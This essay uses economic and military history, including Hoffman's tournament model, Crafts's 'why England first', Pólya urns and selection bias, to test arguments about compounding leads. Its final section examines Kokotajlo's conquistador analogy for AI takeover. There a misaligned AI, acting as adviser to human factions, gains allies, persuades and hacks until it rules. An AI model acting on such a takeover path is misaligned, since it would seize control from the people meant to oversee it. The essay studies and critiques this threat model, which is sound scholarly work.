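The figures for war in Europe fit the model less neatly. On average, the principal powers were at war 71 percent of the time between 1550 and 1600, but only 29 percent between 1750 and 1800, even though Europe's military lead was growing. This is consistent with the model if spending rose enough to make up the difference, since learning depends on total spending. English taxes per head rose seventeenfold between 1578 and 1776. But the decline in war means that its frequency alone is a poor measure of how fast Europeans were learning.

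European weapons certainly improved. Hoffman estimates that the rate of successful fire per French infantryman rose tenfold between 1600 and 1750, as flintlocks replaced slower guns and bayonets let pikemen carry muskets instead. That is about 1.5 percent a year, over four times as fast as British output per head grew during the Great Divergence. In the English navy, firepower relative to crews and ships rose by 0.4 percent a year between 1588 and 1680, while productivity in the main sectors of most preindustrial economies grew by 0.1 percent a year or less. In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, Hoffman (2011) also used prices from England, France and Germany to show that rapid military progress began well before the Industrial Revolution. He has no comparable figures for Asia, so his claim that Asian armies improved more slowly rests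 on histories of who borrowed from whom.

Russia and the Ottoman Empire both fought constantly, so war alone cannot explain why Russia began to lose less often and the Ottomans more often. The Ottomans lost 7 of their 23 wars between 1500 and 1699 and 5 of 9 in the following century, while Russia lost 4 of 11 and then 2 of 17. Hoffman attributes the difference to how easily each could raise resources, because the Ottomans could not tax enough, while Peter the Great's reforms let Russia draft serfs. The numbers of wars are small, though, and chance could account for either change.

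### Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the clearest test, because one condition changed while most others stayed the same. Firearms arrived there in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war, and the warlords used them heavily. According to Hoffman, Japanese armies developed volley fire, in which some musketeers fire while others reload, about twenty years before Europeans did.

Three successive warlords then unified Japan, and from 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns ruled it. With no rivals left at home, the shoguns had little reason to spend money on better guns. Fighting enemies overseas would have required a navy, which the model treats as a high fixed cost. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, one of the unifiers, had invaded Korea in 1592 and 1597 and failed, partly because he lacked a large fleet. Under the shoguns, innovation in gunpowder weapons stopped, and taxes gradually fell as a share of farm output.

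Japan's shoguns disarmed the population but kept their own firearms and required lords to keep theirs, contrary to the popular story that they gave up the gun. The Japanese also remained attached to martial values, which makes a cultural explanation for such a sudden change unlikely. Hoffman's explanation is that one side had won the wars within Japan. The peace that followed made most people better off, but it left Japan with much the same weapons while Europeans went on improving theirs.

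Japan shows how complete victory can end the process that made the winner strong, but not that every dominant power stops improving. The shoguns' weapons improved only through war, and a ruler who could improve weapons through research would not need to fight an enemy to do so. Hoffman makes this point about nineteenth-century Europe, where the powers fought each other less but kept arming against one another and relied increasingly on research, so their technology continued to advance.

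### Objections to the model

Reviewers have found Hoffman's mathematics less persuasive than his history. In a 2016 review, Guillaume Daudin wrote that he enjoyed the book but found the formal model more distracting than helpful. He notes that in the model, Ottoman and European rulers fight each other for the same prize, so low Ottoman taxes must mean that the political cost of raising resources was high. Elsewhere in the book, however, Hoffman argues that glory mattered especially to European kings. If so, the Ottomans may have taxed less because they valued the prize less. Nobody can observe the prize or the political costs directly, and Hoffman concedes that low taxes in China could have the same two explanations. The objection does not affect the four conditions, which depend on how much rulers spent, but it weakens his account of why some spent so little.

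In his review of Hoffman, Peter Turchin doubts that the pursuit of glory set Europe apart, since Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Hideyoshi glorified war as much as Louis XIV did. He thinks intense war selects for warlike societies because they are the ones that survive it. Hoffman similarly traces European rulers' taste for war to the centuries of fighting after the fall of Rome, which set them on a path that reinforced itself. On both accounts, Europe's rivalry fed on itself, and its lead over Asia was a by-product.

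Turchin also reports that the number of independent states in Europe fell from more than 500 in 1450 to about 30 in 1914, which complicates the claim that no member of the group pulled away. Copying kept the survivors' weapons roughly level, but belonging to the leading group did not protect the hundreds of smaller states that disappeared. The model can accommodate this, since two states willing to fight are enough to keep the learning going. Turchin thinks Europe's weapons overtook China's only by 1700, or perhaps 1800. That is later than most people suppose, so gunpowder can explain less of the earlier expansion.

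Several critics look for the causes of the tournament in geography. The rivalry would have ended if one ruler had united Europe, as the Romans had united much of it. Hoffman credits political history for preventing this, including the papacy's long effort to stop a new emperor from dominating the continent. Walter Scheidel, reviewing Hoffman in 2017, accepts most of the argument but thinks western Europe's distance from the steppe mattered more, because mounted nomads were less likely to conquer the region and its rulers had less need of a large empire to hold them off. Turchin agrees. The disagreement may have narrowed, since Hoffman now gives that distance a role in economic growth. If Scheidel is right, the tournament kept running because of a standing advantage, western Europe's location.

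In the harshest review of Hoffman, from 2018, the historian Elizabeth Heath objects that his model assumes rulers everywhere weighed costs and benefits like modern economic agents. She also complains that he treats conquest as more or less inevitable, and passes quickly over how armed trade turned into territorial rule and how local people shaped the outcome. The charge of inevitability does not fit his account of the weapons, since he says plainly that Europe's lead in them was not foreordained. It is a stronger objection to the step from better weapons to empire, because the tournament can explain why European ships carried better guns than Asian ones, but not why the Europeans who sent the ships wanted to govern Bengal.

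The economist Dietz Vollrath reads the same book as an argument for luck. In a blog post that DeLong (2016) quotes in *Must-Read*, he says that Europe met the four conditions through accidents of history. He guesses that "dumb luck" was more than half of the reason Europe got ahead, much as the economic historian Nicholas Crafts had stressed chance in Britain's early industrialisation. Vollrath argues that anyone who wants to credit a special European quality must first show that Europe's lead in firepower was larger than chance would produce.

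This kind of luck is compatible with Hoffman's mechanism. Chance may have decided where rulers met the conditions, but once they did, learning by doing would still have followed. Hoffman suggests that the outcome could easily have been different. If the Mongols had not conquered China in the thirteenth century, it might have remained divided, and the successors of the Southern Song emperors might have had rivals who made guns worth improving.

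## How much can one famous winner prove?

If Europe's rise owed much to chance, as Vollrath guesses, it is weak evidence for any one explanation. Writers on AI also chose this precedent knowing how it ended, and selecting a case on its outcome distorts what anyone can infer from it, even if chance played no part.

Suppose 100 regions in history had gained an early lead and 10 of them had gone on to dominate the rest. A historian who studied only those 10 would correctly find that every dominant region had started with a lead, but would miss the 90 regions that had a lead and never became dominant. Predicting where a small lead in AI is likely to end requires the share of early leads that end in dominance, which is 10 percent in this example. Studying only the winners gives the share of dominant regions that once had an early lead, which is 100 percent. Stories about the conquistadors can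 lead readers to the same mistake if writers pick only the expeditions that succeeded.

### Why was England first?

Selection also makes it hard to tell which of a winner's features mattered. Crafts argued in *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (working paper 1975, journal article 1977) that this makes the question "why was England first?" (that is, ahead of France) impossible to answer. Following other historians, he traced the start of the Industrial Revolution to two inventions of the 1760s, the spinning jenny and the water frame, which both spun many threads at once. He assumed that if these inventions had been made first in France, France would have had the first industrial revolution.

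A statistician would normally approach such a question by collecting data on many countries and fitting an equation like this one:

T = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ + e

Here T is the date of the decisive inventions, a is a constant, and each X is a feature of the country, such as its wages or its scientific institutions. Each b is the effect of the corresponding feature on the date, and e is an error term for everything else. But there was only one first industrial revolution, so nobody can estimate the b's. Adding the countries that industrialised later would not help much, since they were imitating the first.

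Crafts thought the equation was useful anyway, because it brings out two possibilities historians tend to forget. Some of the features they praise because England had them may have held England back. And because of the error term, the same conditions could have led to a range of dates. The error term may stand for real chance, or just for causes historians have yet to identify. Crafts favoured chance, at least for inventions. People search for them in response to prices and needs, but nobody can predict who will succeed or when. If he was right, the country with the lower odds could still win a race that took place only once.

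Crafts gives the example of a football match in the 1932–33 FA Cup, when Walsall, a third-division club, beat Arsenal, one of the strongest teams in England, by two goals to nil. That result doesn't show that Walsall was the better team, meaning the one that would have won most of a long series of matches. A good journalist could still explain how Walsall won that day, and Crafts thought economic historians should aim for a similar account of England.

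He goes a little too far in saying that the result tells us nothing about the odds beforehand. If two teams seem evenly matched, and the better one would win 70 percent of their games, one win raises the probability that the winner is the better team from 50 to 70 percent. We don't conclude that Walsall was better than Arsenal, because Arsenal's record over many matches outweighs a single result.

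England's record before the 1760s was not clearly better than France's. Crafts cites figures from the economic historian W. W. Rostow that show income per head rising by 29 percent in Britain and 27 percent in France between 1700 and 1780. France granted more patents than England in the first half of the century, and French inventors came close to the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Crafts argued that historians had inferred England's superiority from its success and then used that superiority to explain the success. He did not argue that England succeeded by pure luck or that France had been more likely to win.

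Many explanations can fit a single winner. In *Culture and the Great Escape*, Voth still finds two broad, competing accounts of the cultural origins of industrialisation. One explains it by useful knowledge and a new respect for commerce, the other by coercion, including factory discipline and mass schooling.

Crafts separated the question of why England was first from the question of why industrialisation began in the eighteenth century at all. The breakthrough could have been almost inevitable even if its location was not. If, for illustration, English inventors had a 1.8 percent chance of making it each year and French inventors a 1.2 percent chance, there would be about a 95 percent chance that one of them would make it within a century, but England would come first only about 60 percent of the time.

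His later view was more favourable to conventional history. In *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014), he writes that it is reasonably easy to explain why Britain industrialised early, given its markets, high incomes, skilled workers and coal. But none of these advantages changed much just before the Industrial Revolution, so they cannot explain the timing of the key inventions.

Crafts noted in 1975 that the first decisive invention might greatly raise a country's chances of making the next, which would be a compounding advantage. England could therefore have been far more likely than France to make further advances in 1790, even if its prospects had been no better in 1740.

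### How chance can produce a dominant winner

A simple model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how much early luck can affect later results. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next ball has a two-thirds chance of being red.

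The shares of the two colours swing widely at first and then settle. Every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so red ends above 90 percent in a tenth of runs and blue in another tenth. One colour therefore dominates in a fifth of runs, although neither had an advantage at the start.

If the urn starts with two red balls and one blue, red ends with the majority three times in four. Red ends with more than 90 percent of the balls in 19 percent of runs, and blue does so in 1 percent. The early lead therefore results in dominance less than a fifth of the time. But someone who looked only at the runs with a dominant colour would find that the early leader had won 19 times out of 20, and might conclude that an early lead almost guarantees dominance.

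This happens even though the lead has no tendency to grow. A colour with two-thirds of the balls has a two-thirds chance of gaining the next one, so over many runs its average share stays at two-thirds. In Ord's terms this is like r = 1, except that here luck moves the ratio between the two sides around. The results change if the chance of drawing a colour depends more or less strongly on how many balls it has:

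| Chance of drawing a colour is proportional to | Starting with 1 ball each | Starting with 2 balls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of its number of balls | Shares approach 50–50 | Shares approach 50–50 |
| Its number of balls | One colour ends above 90% in 20% of runs | Leader ends with the majority in 75% of runs |
| The square of its number of balls | One colour's share approaches 100% in every run | Leader's share approaches 100% in 88% of runs, follower's in 12% |

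With squares (r = 2), the losing colour eventually stops gaining balls. One colour is then certain to dominate, but two identical colours are equally likely to win. Strong compounding therefore makes it easier to predict that someone will dominate, but it doesn't show that the winner was better to begin with.

Luck matters most when the urn starts with few balls. If it starts with ten of each colour and draws are proportional, one colour ends up with more than 90 percent of the balls in fewer than one run in 100,000. Whole economies in 1760 were more like an urn that starts with many balls, since each had centuries of accumulated wealth and skill. Machine spinning was new, so a few early successes could matter much more.

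One place can also keep a large share of a real industry for decades without taking all of it. According to Crafts, the British cotton industry could not compete with India's under free trade before the Industrial Revolution, but by 1850 Lancashire had about 46 percent of the world's cotton spindles. It still had about 46 percent in 1903, although its wages were several times those in Japan and China. Suppliers, skilled workers and marketing expertise had built up around its mills and were hard to reproduce elsewhere.

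### How much a winner should change our minds

Invented numbers can illustrate how much evidence one winner provides. Suppose the probability that some region ends up dominant is 0.95 if leads usually compound, and 0.6 if they usually don't, because a region can also come to dominate through luck or the decline of its rivals. Seeing a dominant region then multiplies the odds that leads usually compound by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. That would raise an initial probability of 50 percent to 61 percent, or one of 20 percent to 28 percent.

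Even this is too generous if people went looking for a winner. Suppose they could have searched ten separate episodes, each with the same probabilities as before. They would almost certainly find at least one winner whether or not leads usually compound, so finding one should hardly change the odds.

A winner correctly predicted in advance would be stronger evidence of compounding than one identified afterward. Suppose a forecaster picks whichever of five regions is ahead at the start. If leads usually compound, suppose some region becomes dominant with probability 0.95, and that region is the early leader three times out of four. The forecaster is then right with probability 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. If leads do not compound, some region becomes dominant with probability 0.6 and all five have equal chances, so the forecaster is right with probability 0.6/5, or 0.12. A correct forecast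 would therefore multiply the odds of compounding by about six, raising a 50 percent belief to 86 percent.

A forecaster in the year 1000 would probably have picked Song China and been wrong. With the same numbers, that failure would cut the odds of compounding to about a third of their previous value, lowering a 50 percent belief to 25 percent. A forecaster in 1750 could have correctly picked north-western Europe, but it was already ahead by then. The strength of the Great Divergence as evidence for compounding therefore depends on the starting date, which people today choose already knowing the outcome.

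One case can still refute a claim that something is impossible. Europe's rise shows that a group of modest-sized states could come to control most of the world's land, but we can't infer from it how often an early lead ends that way.

### Leads that faded

Other early leads did not last, and the sociologist Jack Goldstone has collected many of them. *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (Goldstone, 2002) introduced the word "efflorescence" for a burst of growth in a premodern economy, in which population and living standards rise together. His examples in *Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone, 2021) include classical Athens, Rome under the Antonine emperors, Baghdad under the caliphs, Song China, Renaissance Italy and Golden Age Holland. Each grew rapidly for a few decades after a set of improvements in farming, transport, production or government, and growth faded once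 these improvements had spread through the economy.

The Dutch case has the best data. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the Dutch improved their ships, fishing and farms, drained land, and used peat and wind for power. War ruined the rival port of Antwerp, and Holland came to dominate trade in the Baltic and the North Atlantic. Its output quadrupled in the century to the 1640s, then never rose more than 2 percent above that peak for more than a hundred years. Income per head grew by 56 percent between the 1540s and the 1590s, but in the early nineteenth century it was only 4 percent higher than in the 1590s.

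Edwards (2013) argues in *Economic Revolution* that China under the Song dynasty began an economic revolution nearly a thousand years before England did, but that China's raised income per head more slowly and did not depend on science.

For a long time, England's rise looked much like an efflorescence. Between 1650 and 1700, income per head grew 0.79 percent a year, helped by a boom in exports of light woollen cloth and a slight fall in population. Over the next half-century, growth dropped to 0.18 percent a year, the same as England's average since the thirteenth century. Goldstone points out that an observer in 1750 looking back over the previous 50 years would have seen no break with the past.

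Broadberry (2020), in a reply also called *Dating the Great Divergence*, objects that "efflorescence" covers two different patterns. Income per head in Song and Ming China rose and later fell back, leaving no upward trend, while in Holland and Britain it rose and then held steady until the next rise. Goldstone had suggested that societies usually kept their gains for generations. Broadberry replies that if this had been normal, income would have trended upward for most of world history, which it did not.

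The distinction matters because a region that keeps its gains can build on them. But keeping them is not enough to produce a growing lead. From 1450 onwards, Japan also had growth spurts followed by plateaus, yet it kept falling behind the leading European economies until the late nineteenth century. It had started from a lower level and grew more slowly.

We can't use Goldstone's list to estimate how often early leads fail, because its cases were also selected by outcome. An efflorescence is a burst of growth that ended, so no lasting success could appear on the list. It would be fairer to choose leaders without regard to what happened to them later, such as by taking the richest economy in Europe at each date. By that rule, Broadberry's series puts Italy in front until 1540, then the Netherlands until 1800, and then Britain, which the United States later overtook. None of the three kept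 its lead. The same rule gives a different result for Western Europe as a whole, whose lead over Asia grew while the leading country within it changed.

### Allen's case against luck

Robert Allen thinks we can explain where the first industrial revolution happened without appealing to luck. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen, 2007), he argues that even if a French inventor had built the first spinning jenny, few people in France would have used it.

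His evidence is that the French obtained the jenny and largely ignored it. John Holker, an English exile working as an inspector of manufactures for the French government, sent his son to Lancashire in 1771 to get one. The government promoted the machine, but France had only about 900 jennies in 1790, almost all in state-supported factories. Britain reportedly had 20,070 in 1788.

Allen calculates what a jenny with 24 spindles was worth to a woman who spun at home. He assumes that she worked 40 percent of a full day on 250 days a year, or the equivalent of 100 full days, and that the jenny tripled what she could spin in an hour. It would then save her about 67 days of work a year. He also assumes that a jenny lasted ten years and that annual upkeep cost a tenth of its price. If we convert his prices into days of a spinner's full-time wages, the results are as follows:

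| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the jenny | 134 days | 311 days |
| Labour saved each year | 66.7 days | 66.7 days |
| Yearly upkeep | 13.4 days | 31.1 days |
| Net saving each year | 53.3 days | 35.6 days |
| Annual return on the purchase | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments at the time paid about 15 percent, so the jenny was well worth buying in England but not in France. For India, where the data are much weaker, Allen estimates a loss of 5.2 percent a year. He concludes that spending years perfecting the machine was worthwhile only in England.

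The calculation depends heavily on what the spinner did with the time she saved. Allen assumes that she worked less and spun the same amount. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese objected in 2011 that she could have spun more instead, which would have made the jenny profitable in France too. On Allen's other figures, a French spinner who worked the same hours and tripled her output would have earned an extra 200 days' wages a year, provided the pay per length of yarn did not fall. She would have recovered the price of the jenny in under two years.

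Allen replied that British households seem to have aimed for a fixed level of consumption and worked only enough to reach it, according to the economic history blog post *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016). The calculation holds in France only if French spinners had similar preferences.

Crafts adds that the jenny would have been profitable in England at a wage of 3.75 pence a day, which English spinners were already earning by 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented it. High wages may have made the jenny worth inventing, but they alone don't explain its timing, which leaves room for chance.

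The slow French adoption is still strong evidence against Crafts's assumption that the country with the decisive inventions would have had the industrial revolution. Allen agrees with Crafts that the first step mattered for what followed. The mule, on which the nineteenth-century cotton industry relied, combined the jenny with the rollers of the water frame, so there would have been no mule without the jenny. Allen and Crafts disagree about whether France could have taken that first step and profited from it.

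### Estimating England's chances

Nobody can rerun the eighteenth century, so Voigtländer and Voth (2006) simulated it in *Why England?*. In their model, random weather makes each year's harvest better or worse. After several good harvests, people have more money left after buying food, so they spend more on manufactured goods and the economy accumulates more machines. Craftsmen then have more opportunities to improve the machines, which raises productivity and encourages further investment.

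Good harvests also lead to more births, and if the population grows faster than the stock of machines, the gains disappear. In England couples married later when times were hard, which kept the birth rate down and incomes up. So the model includes a compounding advantage, but rapid population growth can stop it.

Voigtländer and Voth set the model to match England in 1700 and ran it 1,000 times, each time for 150 years. The results varied widely, and England's actual performance was in the better half. Under French conditions, France had a less than 25 percent chance of industrialising faster than Britain. Under Chinese conditions, even the best run was clearly worse than England's worst run.

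They then changed one feature of England at a time. The median results were:

| Version of England | Growth in income per head | Share of workforce in manufacturing, 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| With its actual conditions in 1700 | 0.34% a year | 49% |
| Without poor relief | 0.33% a year | 48% |
| With China's starting conditions | 0.13% a year | 28% |
| With China's birth rate | −0.15% a year | 5% |

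These results support Crafts's argument about England and France, and Voigtländer and Voth suggest that some accounts of "France's failure" may be finding reasons in hindsight for what was bad luck. If the results are right, luck may have decided which European country industrialized first, but it had little to do with Europe industrializing before China.

These odds depend on the model's assumptions, however. Voigtländer and Voth estimated the effect of machines on productivity from English data, so they assume that the process that worked there was also the one open to other countries. Their result for China relies on a constant birth rate of 4 percent a year, which they derived from Chinese fertility just before its modern decline. The only luck in the model is the weather. Crafts was thinking mainly of luck in invention, and including it would have made the results more varied still.

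### More than one observation

Comparing places within a country is another way around the problem of the single case. *Roots of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2015) uses data on 42 English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Only counties with low wages in the 1760s industrialised, and being close to coal made no measurable difference, because most early machines ran on water power. If high wages and cheap coal had driven industrialisation, as Allen argues for Britain as a whole, the counties that had them should have industrialised most.

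Two other features accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in industrial employment between counties. Industry grew most in counties with many small farms, whose families ate better and grew taller, and where the population was already large relative to the farmland, a sign that many people lived by spinning, weaving or metalwork. Kelly and colleagues also examined 85 French departments and found that height, which reflects childhood nutrition, was again the best predictor.

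The English counties also provide examples of early leads that did not last. In the 1760s, wages were highest in and around London. By the 1830s, northern industrial counties that had been in the bottom quarter for wages were in the top quarter.

These comparisons do not settle the dispute with Allen, since a manufacturer might choose the cheapest county in an expensive country. The 42 counties also shared a government, a market and the same inventions, so they are not 42 independent industrial revolutions. Differences between them can help explain where in England the mills went up, but not why England had the machines before France. To learn how often leads grow, researchers need cases that are more independent of one another and that they did not choose for their outcomes. Records of how 25 technologies spread across many countries come closer, although economists picked those technologies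 because they had become important.

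## Can a small force win without first outgrowing its rivals?

Conquest can bring domination much faster than economic growth can. Between 1519 and 1533, two Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men each took the capitals of the largest empires in the Americas. Western Europe did not overtake Asia in income until more than a century later.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, challenged a common argument about AI in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. According to that argument, nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined, so an AI system that starts out in one laboratory would first have to outgrow the rest of the world or invent weapons against which nobody had a defence. Kokotajlo replied that small forces, such as those of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, have sometimes conquered huge regions with far smaller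 advantages.

### Three expeditions

His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main campaign | 1519–1521 | 1532–1533 | 1506–1513 |
| Europeans at first | 400 to 500 | 167 to 180 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | Aztec Empire, about 6 million people | Inca Empire, about 10 million people | Port cities and larger states around the Indian Ocean |
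| What he won | The capital, Tenochtitlan, and then its empire | The capital, Cuzco, though resistance lasted until 1572 | Strategic ports |

The figures for Mexico and Peru come from Kokotajlo, the blogger Matt Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025), and James Blake Wiener's interview with the writer Kim MacQuarrie about *The Last Days of the Incas*. These sources agree closely on the number of Spaniards, but the number of local allies is much less certain. For the final attack on Tenochtitlan, a Tlaxcalan ruler claimed 20,000, while the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* gives 200,000.

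The Albuquerque column follows Kokotajlo's account, and its end date is too early. Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

### How victories bring allies

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as getting people to obey you. A newcomer with somewhat better weapons and more experience wins a first battle. Some of the defeated and some of their neighbours think others are likely to follow the newcomer, so they join. Their warriors help win the next battle, which brings in more allies, so the newcomer never has to beat everyone at once.

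Cortés's campaign fits this pattern fairly well. The Totonacs joined him first, according to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*. Tlaxcala, a confederacy that had held out against the Aztecs for decades, joined him next, after its warriors had nearly destroyed the Spaniards in battle. When Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519, he had about 250 surviving Spaniards and 6,000 allies. The Aztecs drove him out the following summer, inflicting heavy losses, but Tlaxcala took in the survivors. Some of the people of Tetzcoco, a founding member of the Aztec alliance, also changed sides, according to Penn State University Press's description of a chronicle by one of their descendants. By May 1521 Cortés was back with about 1,000 Spaniards and a huge allied army.

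As a made-up example, suppose a newcomer lands with 500 soldiers in a region of 20 city-states, each with 5,000 warriors. Each of the newcomer's soldiers is worth 12 local warriors, the stronger side always wins without losses, and half of a defeated city's warriors join the winner. The newcomer starts with the strength of 6,000 warriors, which is 6 percent of the cities' combined strength but enough to beat any one of them.

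Each victory then adds 2,500 warriors. After ten victories, local people make up 98 percent of the army, the share Kokotajlo gives for Cortés's army. The ten remaining cities could still win if they united, because their 50,000 warriors would face an army with a strength of 31,000. The unconquered cities lose that chance only after the thirteenth victory.

In Ord's terms this is r = 0, which would shrink one growing economy's relative lead over another. Here the lead becomes overwhelming because each victory also removes an opponent.

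The outcome depends heavily on the first battle. If each soldier is worth 8 local warriors instead of 12, the newcomer has a strength of 4,000, loses to the first city and conquers nothing. If the newcomer is strong enough to win that battle, the size of the conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to recruit. One commenter on the talk compared this to an epidemic, which can spread through a population of any size once it is infectious enough.

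Kokotajlo's own figures for the last battle show a limit to his argument. He gives Cortés 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors and the Aztecs 80,000 to 300,000, so the two armies may have been about equal in size. Cortés did not have to bring more power than the Aztecs himself, but his coalition probably had to come close to matching their power.

Pizarro's shortcut to controlling the Inca empire was to capture its emperor, Atahualpa. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war when Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. For months the Spaniards gave orders through their captive. Then they killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and marched on Cuzco. An empire with a single chain of command was in this respect easier to seize than a region of independent cities.

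### Experience, and the step to AI

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. He asks us to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience. The Portuguese had spent about a century building forts and taking ports along the African coast.

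Kokotajlo later tested some of these ideas by writing down predictions before reading a long history of both conquests. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reports that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro through their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush and kept obeying their emperor while Pizarro held him prisoner. The Aztecs were better informed than Kokotajlo had expected, and he could not decide whether their diplomacy had been worse than the Spaniards'.

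In the AI version of the argument, human factions fight each other, rather than humans fighting robots, and the factions with AI advisers win. By the end the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. Kokotajlo thinks this might not require any new physical technology. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and persuasion could be enough if the AI were about as far ahead of its opponents in cunning as the conquistadors were ahead of theirs. He adds that this could happen even in a world full of slightly weaker AI systems under human control.

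The weakest part of this argument is the step from experience to intelligence. No AI system has practised taking over a world, and Kokotajlo can only suggest that greater intelligence might substitute for that experience. A later post, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, also acknowledges that the comparison assumes an alignment failure, in which the AI has goals its developers did not intend.

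### Disease

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, raised the main objection in comments on the post. He argued that Old World diseases, especially smallpox, destroyed the American empires, and that weapons and strategy mattered relatively little. By the estimate he cited, 60 to 90 percent of the Incas had died, and the survivors were fighting a civil war. If disease was the cause, he said, the lesson for AI might be to worry about engineered pandemics.

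Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that it made too little difference to the odds. A plague that kills 90 percent of a region's people would reduce a 10,000-to-1 numerical disadvantage to 1,000 to 1, and overcoming that would still be remarkable. Barnett disagreed with the arithmetic because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses much of its ability to organise, so its strength falls by far more than 90 percent.

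In Mexico, the timing of the smallpox epidemic supports Kokotajlo's argument. He pointed out in the discussion of his Effective Altruism Forum post that smallpox arrived after Cortés had won over Tlaxcala and fled Tenochtitlan, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. But it came before the final siege, so it may have affected the result. In Peru, the epidemic came before the conquest and helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo thinks Pizarro would have done just as well against a smaller but healthy empire in the middle of a civil war. That may be true, but it assumes a civil war, which disease had helped to cause in Peru.

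For a while Kokotajlo added the caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading three history books. He checked his predictions against the one by William Prescott, whose histories of the two conquests date from the 1840s. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Jason Dyck, 2024) describes how historians have since moved away from Prescott's story of a few brave and technologically advanced Europeans. Kokotajlo's claim that Cortés ruled Mexico for several months before the smallpox came is part of that older story, and Restall rejects it.

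The Portuguese case is the only one of the three without an epidemic, and there Albuquerque took ports instead of an empire. Barnett thought this made it a poor precedent, since successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo replied that one of the ports, Malacca, was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had.

### How large was the gap in weapons?

Kokotajlo's case for worrying about AI depends on the conquistadors having had only a modest advantage. In Peru, at least, their advantage looks large. Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas*, which draws on MacQuarrie's history, describes a few dozen horsemen charging armies of tens of thousands, killing dozens or hundreds of warriors without losing a man, and sometimes routing the whole army. Inca weapons could seldom seriously harm a horse or its rider.

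At the talk, Daniel Filan suggested that armour the enemy cannot pierce is already a kind of superweapon. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had given up their metal armour for Aztec quilted cotton, which was more comfortable and almost as good. HistoryNet confirms that many of them adopted it. Kokotajlo also noted that plenty of conquistadors died in battle and that they were nearly wiped out several times. After reading Prescott, he ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might have been indispensable.

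These replies show that the Spaniards could be beaten, but they could still have had an enormous advantage in open battle. Across the three cases, larger technological gaps also went with larger conquests. Albuquerque took ports from opponents who had guns and, in several battles, more cannon than he did, while Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires whose armies had no steel, horses or gunpowder. This pattern is weak evidence, because there are only three cases and Albuquerque was only aiming for ports, but it suggests that conquests on the scale of Mexico and Peru are a precedent for a large technological lead rather than a small one.

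### Whose victory was it?

Restall and other historians question whether a few hundred Spaniards conquered anything on their own. Dyck says it is misleading to ask how so few defeated so many. In the newer histories, local rulers used the Spaniards for their own purposes. Restall regrets the phrase "native allies" because local leaders often arranged the alliances. The historian Laura Matthew writes in *Memories of Conquest* (2012) that taking the allies' leadership and numbers seriously makes it hard to think of the conquest as Spanish expansion at all.

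According to Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to Tenochtitlan and planned the massacre at Cholula on the way, to punish a city that had left their alliance for the Aztecs. In this account, Montezuma, the Aztec emperor, was never Cortés's puppet and housed the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities, and the final siege was a war between local factions. According to HistoryNet, Restall considers Cortés himself "a mediocre captain" and incredibly lucky.

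If Restall is right, Kokotajlo gives the conquistadors too much credit for cunning. But Kokotajlo's mechanism depends on allies who join for their own reasons, so the objection doesn't undermine it. *Native conquistadors*, by the archaeologist David Carballo (2021), partly explains how the Spaniards ended up in control. Powerful Mesoamerican cities usually taxed the places they defeated and left them to run their own affairs. Tlaxcala's leaders knew what they wanted from the alliance, but they expected something similar from Spain, which was beginning to impose direct rule.

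Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century. The Kaqchikels of Guatemala allied with the conquistador Pedro de Alvarado and later rebelled against the Spaniards twice. The Spaniards also took control gradually, at first leaving much of the existing tribute system in place and working through local elites.

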